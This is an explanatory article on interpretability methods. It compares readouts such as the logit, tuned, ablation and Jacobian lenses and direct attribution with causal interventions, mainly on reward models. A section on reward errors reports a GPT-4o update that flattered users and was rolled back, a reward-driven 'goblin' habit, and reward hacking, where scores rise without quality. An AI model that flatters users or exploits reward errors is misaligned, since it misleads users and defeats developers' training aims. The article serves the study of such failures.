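# When observational readouts and causal interventions disagree about which parts of a model matter

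## Model components, reward heads and two ways to measure importance

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of this work tries to find which parts of a network matter for some behaviour, such as which layers make a chatbot refuse a request or make a scoring model rate one answer above another. Researchers either run the model normally and read numbers off its internal state, or change something inside the model and measure how far the output moves. The two methods often rank the parts differently, so reading can't always replace changing, even though it takes much less computation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the methods on two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while developers train it, and found the rankings roughly unrelated in one and mildly reversed in the other.

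### A transformer as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and anything that adds to it (a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP) counts here as a component.

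Since every step is an addition, the last state is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the layers to get, for a model with L of them:

h_final = h_0 + (attn_1 + mlp_1) + … + (attn_L + mlp_L)

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, before any layer has acted. The terms in the formula add up, but they do not vary independently. For example, the output of attn_5 depends on everything that layers 1 to 4 added before it. This dependence causes most of the difficulty in measuring importance.

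To predict the next token, a language model multiplies h_final by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the logit for "Paris" is a sum with one term for each component.

Normalisation complicates the division of the logits into component contributions. Before the unembedding, the model divides h_final by a measure of its overall size, which depends on all the components together. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) freeze the divisor at its value in the run under study, which makes the logits exactly linear in the component outputs. This is a fair way to attribute the logits of a completed run, but removing a component also changes the divisor, and therefore the contributions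 of all the other components.

### The reward head and the preference pair

A reward model is almost the same network with a different ending. Developers take a trained language model, remove the unembedding matrix, and put a single vector w_r and a constant b in its place:

r = w_r · h_final + b

This last layer is the reward head, and w_r is the reward direction. The state h_final comes from the end of the text, usually from the end-of-sequence token (*Probing Preference Representations*, 2025). This design is still used at large scale. For example, the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is the chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a linear predictor on top of its last hidden layer.

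The reward splits up in the same way as a logit. Nadaf takes the dot product of w_r with each term in the sum, giving w_r · attn_1, w_r · mlp_1 and so on, each a signed amount of reward. A model with 32 layers has 64 such terms, plus one for the starting vector and one for b. As Nadaf says, the split is exact, provided that, as with logits, the divisor in the final normalisation keeps its original value. Reward models are easier to study than chatbots in one respect, because they have one output number to explain instead of tens of thousands.

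The training data consist of preference pairs. A labeller sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training lowers the average of −log P over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected ones down. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave each probability unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. The quantity worth explaining is the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair, and b cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The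 pair also gives a researcher the two comparable inputs needed to swap activations between runs.

### How reward errors reach the trained model

Further training aims to raise the score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Whatever earns reward becomes more common in the policy's responses, including things that earn it by mistake.

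*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show why a reward model can look good in testing and still cause harm. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model mixes quality with a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and quality correlate at about 0.88 across the policy's initial answers, because the worst answer is so rare. But that answer has the highest score, so a policy trained hard enough on the reward will end up giving it almost every time.

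OpenAI has documented two cases of reward errors in its own products. In April 2025 it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes to GPT-4o. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, but the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to roll it back three days after release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the second case in more detail, attributing the frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where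 the reward did not apply. OpenAI does not say what kind of model computed the reward signals, so these cases illustrate reward errors in general rather than the workings of a reward head.

Cleaning the labels would not remove every error. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, so it came from the underlying language model. They found it by scoring every token in the vocabulary, a purely behavioural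 method, but such differences are also a reason to examine a model's internals, because the preference pairs would not reveal them.

A defect in a reward model is a risk to the policy, and the size of that risk depends on how the training goes. Nadaf's claim that a policy trained on the wrong preferences "inherits those preferences exactly, often amplified" is therefore probably too strong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on the policy. If a bad output scores above the truly best one, training can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but quality does not. If the bad output scores above the policy's starting average but below the best output, the policy may merely stall near it for a while. The strength of the training matters too. Lambert describes the usual pattern in over-optimised runs, where the reward keeps climbing while real quality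 peaks and then falls, and notes that developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

### Readouts, interventions and kinds of effect

A readout is a quantity that a researcher computes from an unmodified run. One example is the projection of the last MLP's output onto w_r. Another is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate residual stream to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues call the logit lens correlational because it shows what someone can decode from a state, which need not be what later layers use.

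An intervention changes an internal activation and reruns the rest of the model. The new value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the same component's value on another input. In a reward model, the natural choice is to insert the activation from the rejected response into the run on the chosen response and record how much the reward falls.

Causal inference has a notation for interventions. In this notation, u is the input, Y is the output, and Z is the component of interest, whose normal value on u is z. Then do(Z = z′) means that Z is set to z′ regardless of its inputs, and Y(u | do(Z = z′)) is the resulting output. McGrath and colleagues use this notation to separate three quantities. For example, a reward model might have two components. Component A adds 2 to the reward. Component B comes later and adds half of whatever A added, which is 1. The total reward is 3. A researcher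 then sets A to zero.

- The total effect is Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u), with everything downstream free to react. B falls to zero along with A, the reward goes from 3 to 0, and the total effect is −3.
- The direct effect is Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u), where M stands for all the other components and m(u) for their values in the normal run. B stays at 1, the reward goes from 3 to 1, and the direct effect is −2.
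- The indirect effect is Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u), where m̃ holds the values of the other components after the ablation (the removal of A) while Z itself is back to normal. A stays at 2, B is at 0, the reward goes from 3 to 2, and the indirect effect is −1.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the example is linear, but they don't have to in a real network. B's response was an arbitrary choice. With a different response, the direct effect of removing A would still be −2, but the total effect could be any number, including zero.

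The contrast between reading and intervening is less clean than it sounds. McGrath and colleagues show that projecting a component's output onto the output weights, with the normalisation frozen, gives the direct effect of setting that component to zero, apart from the sign. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate this effect without running the intervention. Direct attribution is therefore a readout that equals a causal quantity, though a narrow one. Ablation measures the total effect, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

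The score comes from the last token, so a component can affect it directly only through what it adds at that position. What the component adds at earlier tokens can affect the score only through an attention head in a later layer, which counts as an indirect effect. A component could therefore be essential in the middle of a response and still have a direct attribution of zero.

Gradient methods fall between readouts and interventions. Intervening is slow because each component needs its own run. On a single A100 graphics processor, Nadaf reports about 10 seconds to attribute the reward for one preference pair and about 30 minutes to patch all 64 components. Attribution patching avoids most of those runs. It estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the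 output with respect to that activation. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough for all the components. The result is a readout by the definition above, because nothing inside the model changes, but it estimates an intervention's total effect. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the output changes linearly with the activation.

### Comparing two rankings

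To rank components, a researcher computes one number for each and sorts them from largest to smallest, usually by absolute value. Using absolute values ranks a component that raises the reward by 3 equally with one that lowers it by 3, which makes sense if the question is how much each matters, not whether it raises or lowers the reward.

Spearman correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. With n components and no ties it is

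ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks. Suppose attribution ranks five components 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and patching ranks the same five 4, 5, 3, 1, 2. The squared differences add up to 36, and ρ is −0.8, so the rankings are close to reversed. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give values around 0. With 64 components, chance alone produces a value beyond about 0.25 in either direction roughly one time in twenty, so small correlations from a single input deserve little weight.

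Spearman correlation treats all ranks alike, so it can mislead when most of the 64 components do almost nothing. Their order is then close to noise, which pulls ρ towards zero even if both methods agree on the few components that matter. Top-k overlap compares only the k highest components from each ranking. It is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one (the Jaccard index). With k = 10, two lists that share five components score 5/15, or 0.33. Two random lists would typically share one or two and score around 0.08.

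Studies also differ in what they correlate over. Barez and colleagues propose intervention-effect agreement, which measures whether the attribution score and intervention effect of a fixed set of components correlate across inputs. Nadaf fixes a preference pair and correlates across components. A method could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, because the first tests whether it tracks when a component matters and the second whether it identifies which components matter most.

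With these definitions, evidence can at least partly answer three questions about the disagreement between the two families of methods. First, how often do their rankings differ, and by how much, across more than a handful of inputs? Second, do they differ because later components react to the intervention, because the intervention pushes the model into states it would never reach by itself, or because the readout misses most of the computation? Third, which claims about a reward model can each kind of evidence support, such as the claim that it does not reward flattery, or that removing one component would stop it from rewarding flattery?

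## The logit lens and direct attribution

A model's output weights normally act on the final residual-stream state, but they can be applied to any vector of the same length. The logit lens applies them to the state after an earlier layer, and direct attribution applies them to the output of one component. Both methods require a single ordinary forward pass and no extra training.

### The lens as a running sum

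The logit lens dates from 2020. A researcher runs the model on a text, saves the residual stream after some layer l at the position of interest, applies the final normalisation as if this were the last state, multiplies by the unembedding, and looks at which tokens get the highest logits:

lens_l = Norm(h_l) · W_U

Applying the logit lens at every layer shows how a prediction forms. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model with the input "A B C A B". The lens might show C, the natural continuation, entering the top twenty predictions at layer 6 and ranking first at the last layer.

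*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the model's logits as a function of h_l, the hidden state at layer l, plus everything that later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so its reading is exactly what the model would output if a researcher removed every later layer. The reading is therefore a causal quantity, but the intervention it corresponds to is very crude.

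Direct attribution applies the same weights to one component at a time. Suppose a three-layer model is completing "The capital of France is", and we track the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "London". (As with reward scores, only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.) With invented numbers, all divided by the same final divisor:

| Component | Direct contribution | Running sum |
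| --- | --- | --- |
| h_0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| attn_1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| mlp_1 | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| attn_2 | +1.5 | 1.9 |
| mlp_2 | +0.4 | 2.3 |
| attn_3 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| mlp_3 | +2.3 | 4.0 |

The logit lens gives 0.4 after layer 1, 2.3 after layer 2 and 4.0 after layer 3, the final layer. Direct attribution splits layer 3's increase of 1.7 into −0.6 from attention and +2.3 from the MLP.

In practice the match is a little looser, because the lens usually divides each state by its own size. If the state after layer 2 is half as large as the final one, the lens gives 4.6 there instead of 2.3. Layer 3 then seems to weaken the preference for "Paris", even though its components strengthen it.

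### The reward-model versions

Nadaf defines the Reward Lens at layer l as w_r · h_l + b, computes it for both responses in a preference pair, and subtracts one from the other. Across layers, the differences form a curve that ends at the model's final preference. Nadaf also records the "crystallisation depth", the point where the curve first reaches half its final value.

The two models in the study are Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, each with 32 layers. On up to 200 preference pairs in each of four categories, Skywork's average crystallisation depth was between 0.90 and 0.93 of the way through the network. ArmoRM's was between 0.64 and 0.78 and varied much more from pair to pair. Component attribution put most of Skywork's reward signal in the last few MLPs. In both models the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category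 tabulated. The depth and attribution results are not independent, because the lens is the running sum of the contributions. If the last MLPs contribute most, the curve has to rise late.

ArmoRM fits this algebra poorly because it has no single reward direction. It predicts 19 separate quality scores and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions instead, so the contributions explain an average score, not the reward the model outputs.

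### What to do about the final normalisation

The usual normalisation layer, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices.

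The usual way to handle the division is to freeze the divisor at its value in the completed run, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes. Each contribution then equals the direct effect of setting its component to zero, but only if the divisor also stays frozen when the component is zeroed.

Actually removing a component changes the divisor. Suppose the state is (4, 3) and, for simplicity, the divisor is its length, 5. If the output weights read only the first entry, the output is 4/5, or 0.8. A component that wrote (0, 3) has a direct attribution of zero. Without it, the state is (4, 0), the divisor is 4 and the output is 1.0. The component therefore lowered the output by 0.2, solely by increasing the state's length.

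Baroni and colleagues measured how much this matters for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they compared direct attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and recomputed the normalisation. Over 1,000 sequences, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to work with a fixed normalisation divisor, and the discrepancy fell to zero. Fine-tuning alone did not help, since a control copy that kept its normalisation had a discrepancy of 58%.

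The 49% probably overstates the problem for reward models. It concerns the raw logit of one token, so it includes shifts common to all tokens, which would cancel in a difference between two logits. But some components seem to act mainly by changing the divisor. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but push all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with an average changed the original model's loss but had no effect in the version with a fixed divisor. Direct attribution to a logit difference would attribute almost nothing to such neurons.

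Nadaf's account of the normalisation is inconsistent. Nadaf writes that the lens computes w_r · h_l without the final normalisation, which the model's actual reward includes, and calls the mismatch small. Nadaf also writes that the contributions plus b should match the model's own reward to floating-point precision, and that the library's tests check this. These claims can't both be true of a model with a final normalisation, unless the code applies the divisor at a step that the paper leaves out.

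For a single response, omitting the divisor would be fairly harmless, since it rescales every contribution by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. (This assumes that w_r already includes the layer's learned weights.) But a preference pair has two runs, each with its own divisor, so omitting them can change how much a component contributes to the score gap. Suppose a component's output has a projection of 6 onto w_r in both runs, and the divisors are 2 for the chosen response and 3 for the rejected one. The component contributes 3 points to the chosen score and 2 to the rejected score, so it accounts for 1 point of the gap. Without the divisors, it would appear to contribute nothing to the gap. Nadaf reports that crystallisation depth hardly depends on how the lens treats the normalisation, but the component rankings might still depend on it.

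### One coordinate system for all layers

A lens reading from an early layer is meaningful only if that layer stores its information along the directions that the output weights read. The additive residual stream encourages layers to share a coordinate system but doesn't force them to. A layer could move information to other directions, and the final output would be the same if a later layer moved it back.

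The assumption holds better in some models than in others. On GPT-2, lens readings move fairly steadily towards the final answer. Belrose and colleagues found much worse results on the open model families GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token itself. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and because results vary so much between families, a researcher would have to check the lens again on any newer one.

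Even readable lens output can mislead, because the lens can favour certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues found this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the averages for the model's final predictions. The two should roughly agree if the lens accurately shows the model's intermediate guess. At most layers they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

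Part of the cause is that the lens formula sets the later layers' contribution to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model can come to rely on that vector, and the lens leaves it out. The directions in which the states vary most also change gradually with depth. Fitted lenses, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, correct for such changes with a matrix estimated separately for each layer.

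The arithmetic of direct attribution works even if layers don't share a coordinate system, because whatever an early layer wrote is still a term in the final sum. But the lens output at layer 5 is the sum of the contributions up to that layer. If that sum is gibberish, the individual terms are unlikely to describe what the early components do for the model, which may be to prepare information for later components.

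This problem is harder to notice in a reward model. When the logit lens fails on a language model, the researcher sees nonsense tokens, but the Reward Lens returns a plausible-looking number at every layer, whether or not w_r means anything there. Nadaf found that the two models' curves correlated at 0.81 to 0.85 on a representative pair from each of three categories. This is only weak evidence that the early readings are meaningful, because any two curves that start near zero and climb to a final value will correlate fairly well.

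### Readouts that follow indirect paths

Some newer readouts are also designed to credit components that affect the output only through later ones. They trace these indirect paths backwards, still using a single unmodified run.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start at the final residual state and ask which of the vectors that sum to it are closest to it. For a sum y and one of its terms z, they define

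proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A term's importance is its share of the total proximity. The algorithm keeps the terms above a threshold, moves to the earlier states they came from, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the input. To split an attention head's output by source token, it treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants.

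Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The proximities are 4, 2 and 0, so the importances are 67%, 33% and 0%. The last vector lowered the first entry by 1, but importances are never negative, so they don't show this opposition. They also measure closeness to the whole state, regardless of which output the researcher cares about. In a reward model, a component could write a large vector orthogonal to w_r, leave the reward unchanged except through the divisor, and still rank near the top.

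Ferrando and Voita tried the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Most heads on the resulting routes were ones that earlier researchers had found by patching. The routes also contained several heads that are active on almost any text, but these disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences in which no name repeats. The method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

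Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, add signs and a target. Their method, UNPACK, starts from ordinary direct attribution with a frozen divisor, which gives each component a positive or negative credit towards a chosen token. Because the starting point is just a direction, w_r should work as well. UNPACK then divides each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input. An attention head matches a query from the current position against keys from this and earlier positions to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to mix the values at those positions. UNPACK sends a third of the head's credit back along each of the query, key and value branches. The researchers chose this equal split rather than deriving it from the model.

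UNPACK also scores how strongly each component influences the later attention layers or MLPs. Chen and colleagues compared these scores with the damage from removing the component's output from those layers' inputs. The average Spearman correlation within a layer ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is much better agreement than Nadaf found, but the comparison was also easier, because the readout and the intervention concerned the same connection and the researchers tested about five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores.

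On the "Mary and John" task, components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. Components that earlier work had confirmed by patching lost much of their credit when no name was repeated. Without matched control prompts, the two groups would have looked alike. Attribution on a preference pair includes a partial control, because a component that adds the same amount to both scores doesn't change the gap between them.

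Chen and colleagues say clearly that UNPACK measures contribution, not causal effect, and the two can differ substantially. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with scores of 8 and 0, and two earlier components each supply 4 of the 8. The attention weight on the first token is σ(8), or 0.9997. Proportional attribution gives each component half the credit. Removing either one only lowers the weight to σ(4), or 0.98, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. UNPACK and information flow routes cannot predict this because both describe the original run, with its attention weights already set. They also miss any compensation by later components after a removal.

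## Fitted lenses and how well they match interventions

The tuned lens, the ablation lens and the Jacobian lens each extend the logit lens with values estimated from data for each layer. They differ mainly in what those values are meant to capture, so the same residual-stream state can produce three different readings. Researchers have tested all three against interventions and found much better agreement than Nadaf found in reward models, though these tests did not rank components.

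### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues puts an affine map, meaning a matrix and a constant vector, between the state and the logit lens:

tuned_l = Norm(A_l h_l + b_l) · W_U

The vector b_l approximates the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix A_l maps layer l's directions to those of the final layer. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Because the lens is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the true next token, encoding facts about text that the model lacks would not reduce its loss. A reading at layer 10 is therefore the best estimate of the model's final prediction that an affine map can produce from that layer's state.

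Such a guess can be accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose a researcher fits a tuned lens to a reward model by predicting the final score from an early state at the last token. That state already encodes whether the response is long, but attention heads add information about whether it is correct only in later layers. The model gives 2 points to correct responses and 0 to wrong ones, whatever their length. If 80% of long responses and 40% of short ones are correct, the best prediction is 1.6 points for a long response and 0.8 for a short one. The lens would therefore attribute 0.8 points to length, but changing the length feature inside the model would not change the score.

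Belrose and colleagues check for this kind of error with a procedure they call causal basis extraction:

1. Take a direction v in the residual stream at layer l and erase it, by setting each state's component along v to its average over the dataset.
2. Measure the influence of v as the average KL divergence between the lens's predictions before and after the erasure.
3. Search for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
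4. Erase each of these directions from the model's own state at layer l, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the final prediction moves.

At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction showed the pattern the length example would produce, a large influence on the lens and little on the model. The match was weaker for directions with almost no influence on the lens. These still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model was using some information that the lens did not use.

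The figure of 0.89 isn't comparable to the near-zero and negative correlations in Nadaf's study, because it comes from ranking directions within one layer's state rather than components. Many components write along any given direction, and one attention head may spread its output over dozens of directions. A researcher could therefore know the exact importance of every direction at layer 18 without knowing which heads or MLPs to credit. Erasure at layer 18 can also affect computation only in the last quarter of the network.

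Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens's predictions and the model's change in the same way, not only by similar amounts. They replaced the state's content along the ten most influential directions at a layer with content from a random other input, one token at a time. In Pythia 160M, the two sets of predictions changed more similarly in later layers. The tuned lens matched the model's changes somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer.

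### The ablation lens

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, raise the same worry as the length example: an affine map can exploit directions that merely predict what attention will bring in later. Their alternative has no translation matrix. To read the state at the last token after layer i, they replace the output of every later attention layer at that token with a constant vector and let the model's own MLPs run as usual. They fit the constants by gradient descent, choosing a_(i+1), …, a_N to minimise

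E_x [ L(M_a(x), M(x)) ]

where M(x) is the full model's prediction, M_a(x) is the prediction with the constants in place, and L measures the difference between them. They call this the Optimal Constant Attention lens.

A reading shows what the model would predict from the information that had reached the last token by layer i, if no more arrived from other tokens. Strictly speaking, this is an intervention, not a readout. The lens also leaves less room for shortcuts because it has fewer fitted values. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so a reading uses at most about 77,000 fitted values, compared with about 2.6 million for one matrix of the tuned lens. The lens still predicts better than the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, where its loss falls below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens does not reach even at the last layer.

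Li and Janson turn the two tests by Belrose and colleagues into scores that run from −1 to 1. Magnitude correlation measures whether the erasures that change the lens's prediction most also change the model's prediction most. Direction similarity measures whether the two predictions move the same way. In Li and Janson's plots, the ablation lens scores higher than the tuned lens on both measures at every layer. Much of this advantage is probably built in. The ablation lens passes the altered state through the same MLPs as the model, so only the frozen attention outputs can make the two predictions differ.

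The ablation lens could show by which layer of a reward model the last token has received enough information to determine the score, since the reward head reads only that token. It would not identify which components supplied the information.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, fit their lens to derivatives instead of predictions. Take the state at layer l and position t, nudge one of its entries, and see how each entry of the final state at a position t′ moves in response. The table of all these rates of change is a square matrix, the Jacobian. The Jacobian lens averages it over about 1,000 prompts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

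J_l = E_(t, t′≥t, prompt) [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

lens_l = Norm(J_l h_l) · W_U

If J_l were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. A reading lists the tokens that the state would make more likely, now or later in the text, on average across many contexts. Estimating the state's effect in a particular prompt would instead require that prompt's own Jacobian.

The method also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, and researchers can edit a state along these directions. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let c hold the state's coordinates along them. Exchanging the two coordinates gives c′, and the edited state is

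h_new = h + V(c′ − c)

Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues applied such swaps to questions with an unstated middle step. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category. The model's top answer fitted the replacement in 54% of trials on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

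Swapping the animal, which is the middle step, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction contained a little of the answer "8" and the animal swap worked by changing the answer directly, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Another experiment shows that a signal's size can be a poor predictor of its effect. The researchers built a direction for each middle step without using the lens, by averaging the states over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average for all middle steps. They then split each direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part usually held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it alone produced the intended answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping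 the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

The lens does less well as a general guide to what matters. In one test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures came when the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap.

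In other cases the lens clearly shows a concept that has no effect on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

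A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens, so a concept's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed line widths, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no character count appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for the counts did not move the breaks. The count appeared only when a question required it. Similarly, in a broader test, erasing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on the two-step questions close to zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected.

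### Does the tuned lens skip steps?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known word that was in neither the input nor the predicted output, and the score depended on how high the lens ranked that word at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two sets and a substantial lead on the other four, and the tuned lens came last.

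The interventions gave a similar result. Measured by KL divergence, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the middle step of the two-step questions changed the output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along the Jacobian directions also succeeded more often in all three Claude models.

They argue that the tuned lens performs poorly because its training rewards only giving the answer, so it skips to it. On a prompt where the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Its early readings may reveal even less about the state. In roughly the first third of the network, the fitted matrix A_l is close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b_l, which is the same for every input.

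The skipping seems well established, but this comparison was bound to count it as a failure. The prompts require a word that differs from the output, so even a lens that reported the output perfectly would fail. The tuned lens also didn't always miss the required word entirely. In some layers, "Mars" appeared at lower ranks, behind the predictions of the answer.

Skipping is also compatible with the correlation of 0.89 that Belrose and colleagues found. Suppose a state contains "Mars" and later layers turn it into "red". Erasing the "Mars" direction would make "red" less likely in both the model and the tuned lens, so the lens would pass the causal test even though it labels the "Mars" direction "red". The lens is therefore a poor tool for finding out what a state contains, though it is a reasonable one for finding out which output the state leads to.

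The cause of the skipping is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the tuned lens's objective being correlational instead of causal. But because the Jacobian lens covers only single-token words, they also built a correlational "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, using the average state just before each word. It sometimes skips ahead too, but on two-step questions with single-token middle steps it performed about as well as the Jacobian lens, both in showing the middle word and in swaps. Fitting to correlations can evidently find directions that the model uses, so it can't be the whole reason the tuned lens fails.

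### The failed reproduction on GPT-2

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 found the opposite. It mainly scored each lens by the rank it gave the model's own top next token, over 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens ranked this token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. At early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked it in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it within the top 43.

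Some of this came from the fitting. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the reference implementation leaves out the first 16 positions of each prompt because the states there have unusual statistics. On GPT-2 small, leaving them out improved the average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 1,900, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to about 400. The logit lens still did better everywhere. The small fitting sample, first 30 and then 150 text sequences, is a less likely cause, since Gurnee and colleagues found that fitting on ten prompts was enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5.

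However, the main score doesn't test what the Jacobian lens is meant to measure. Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness, finding that their lens agrees least of the three with the model's next-token prediction through most of the network. They consider this desirable because a state can contain a concept that the model isn't about to output.

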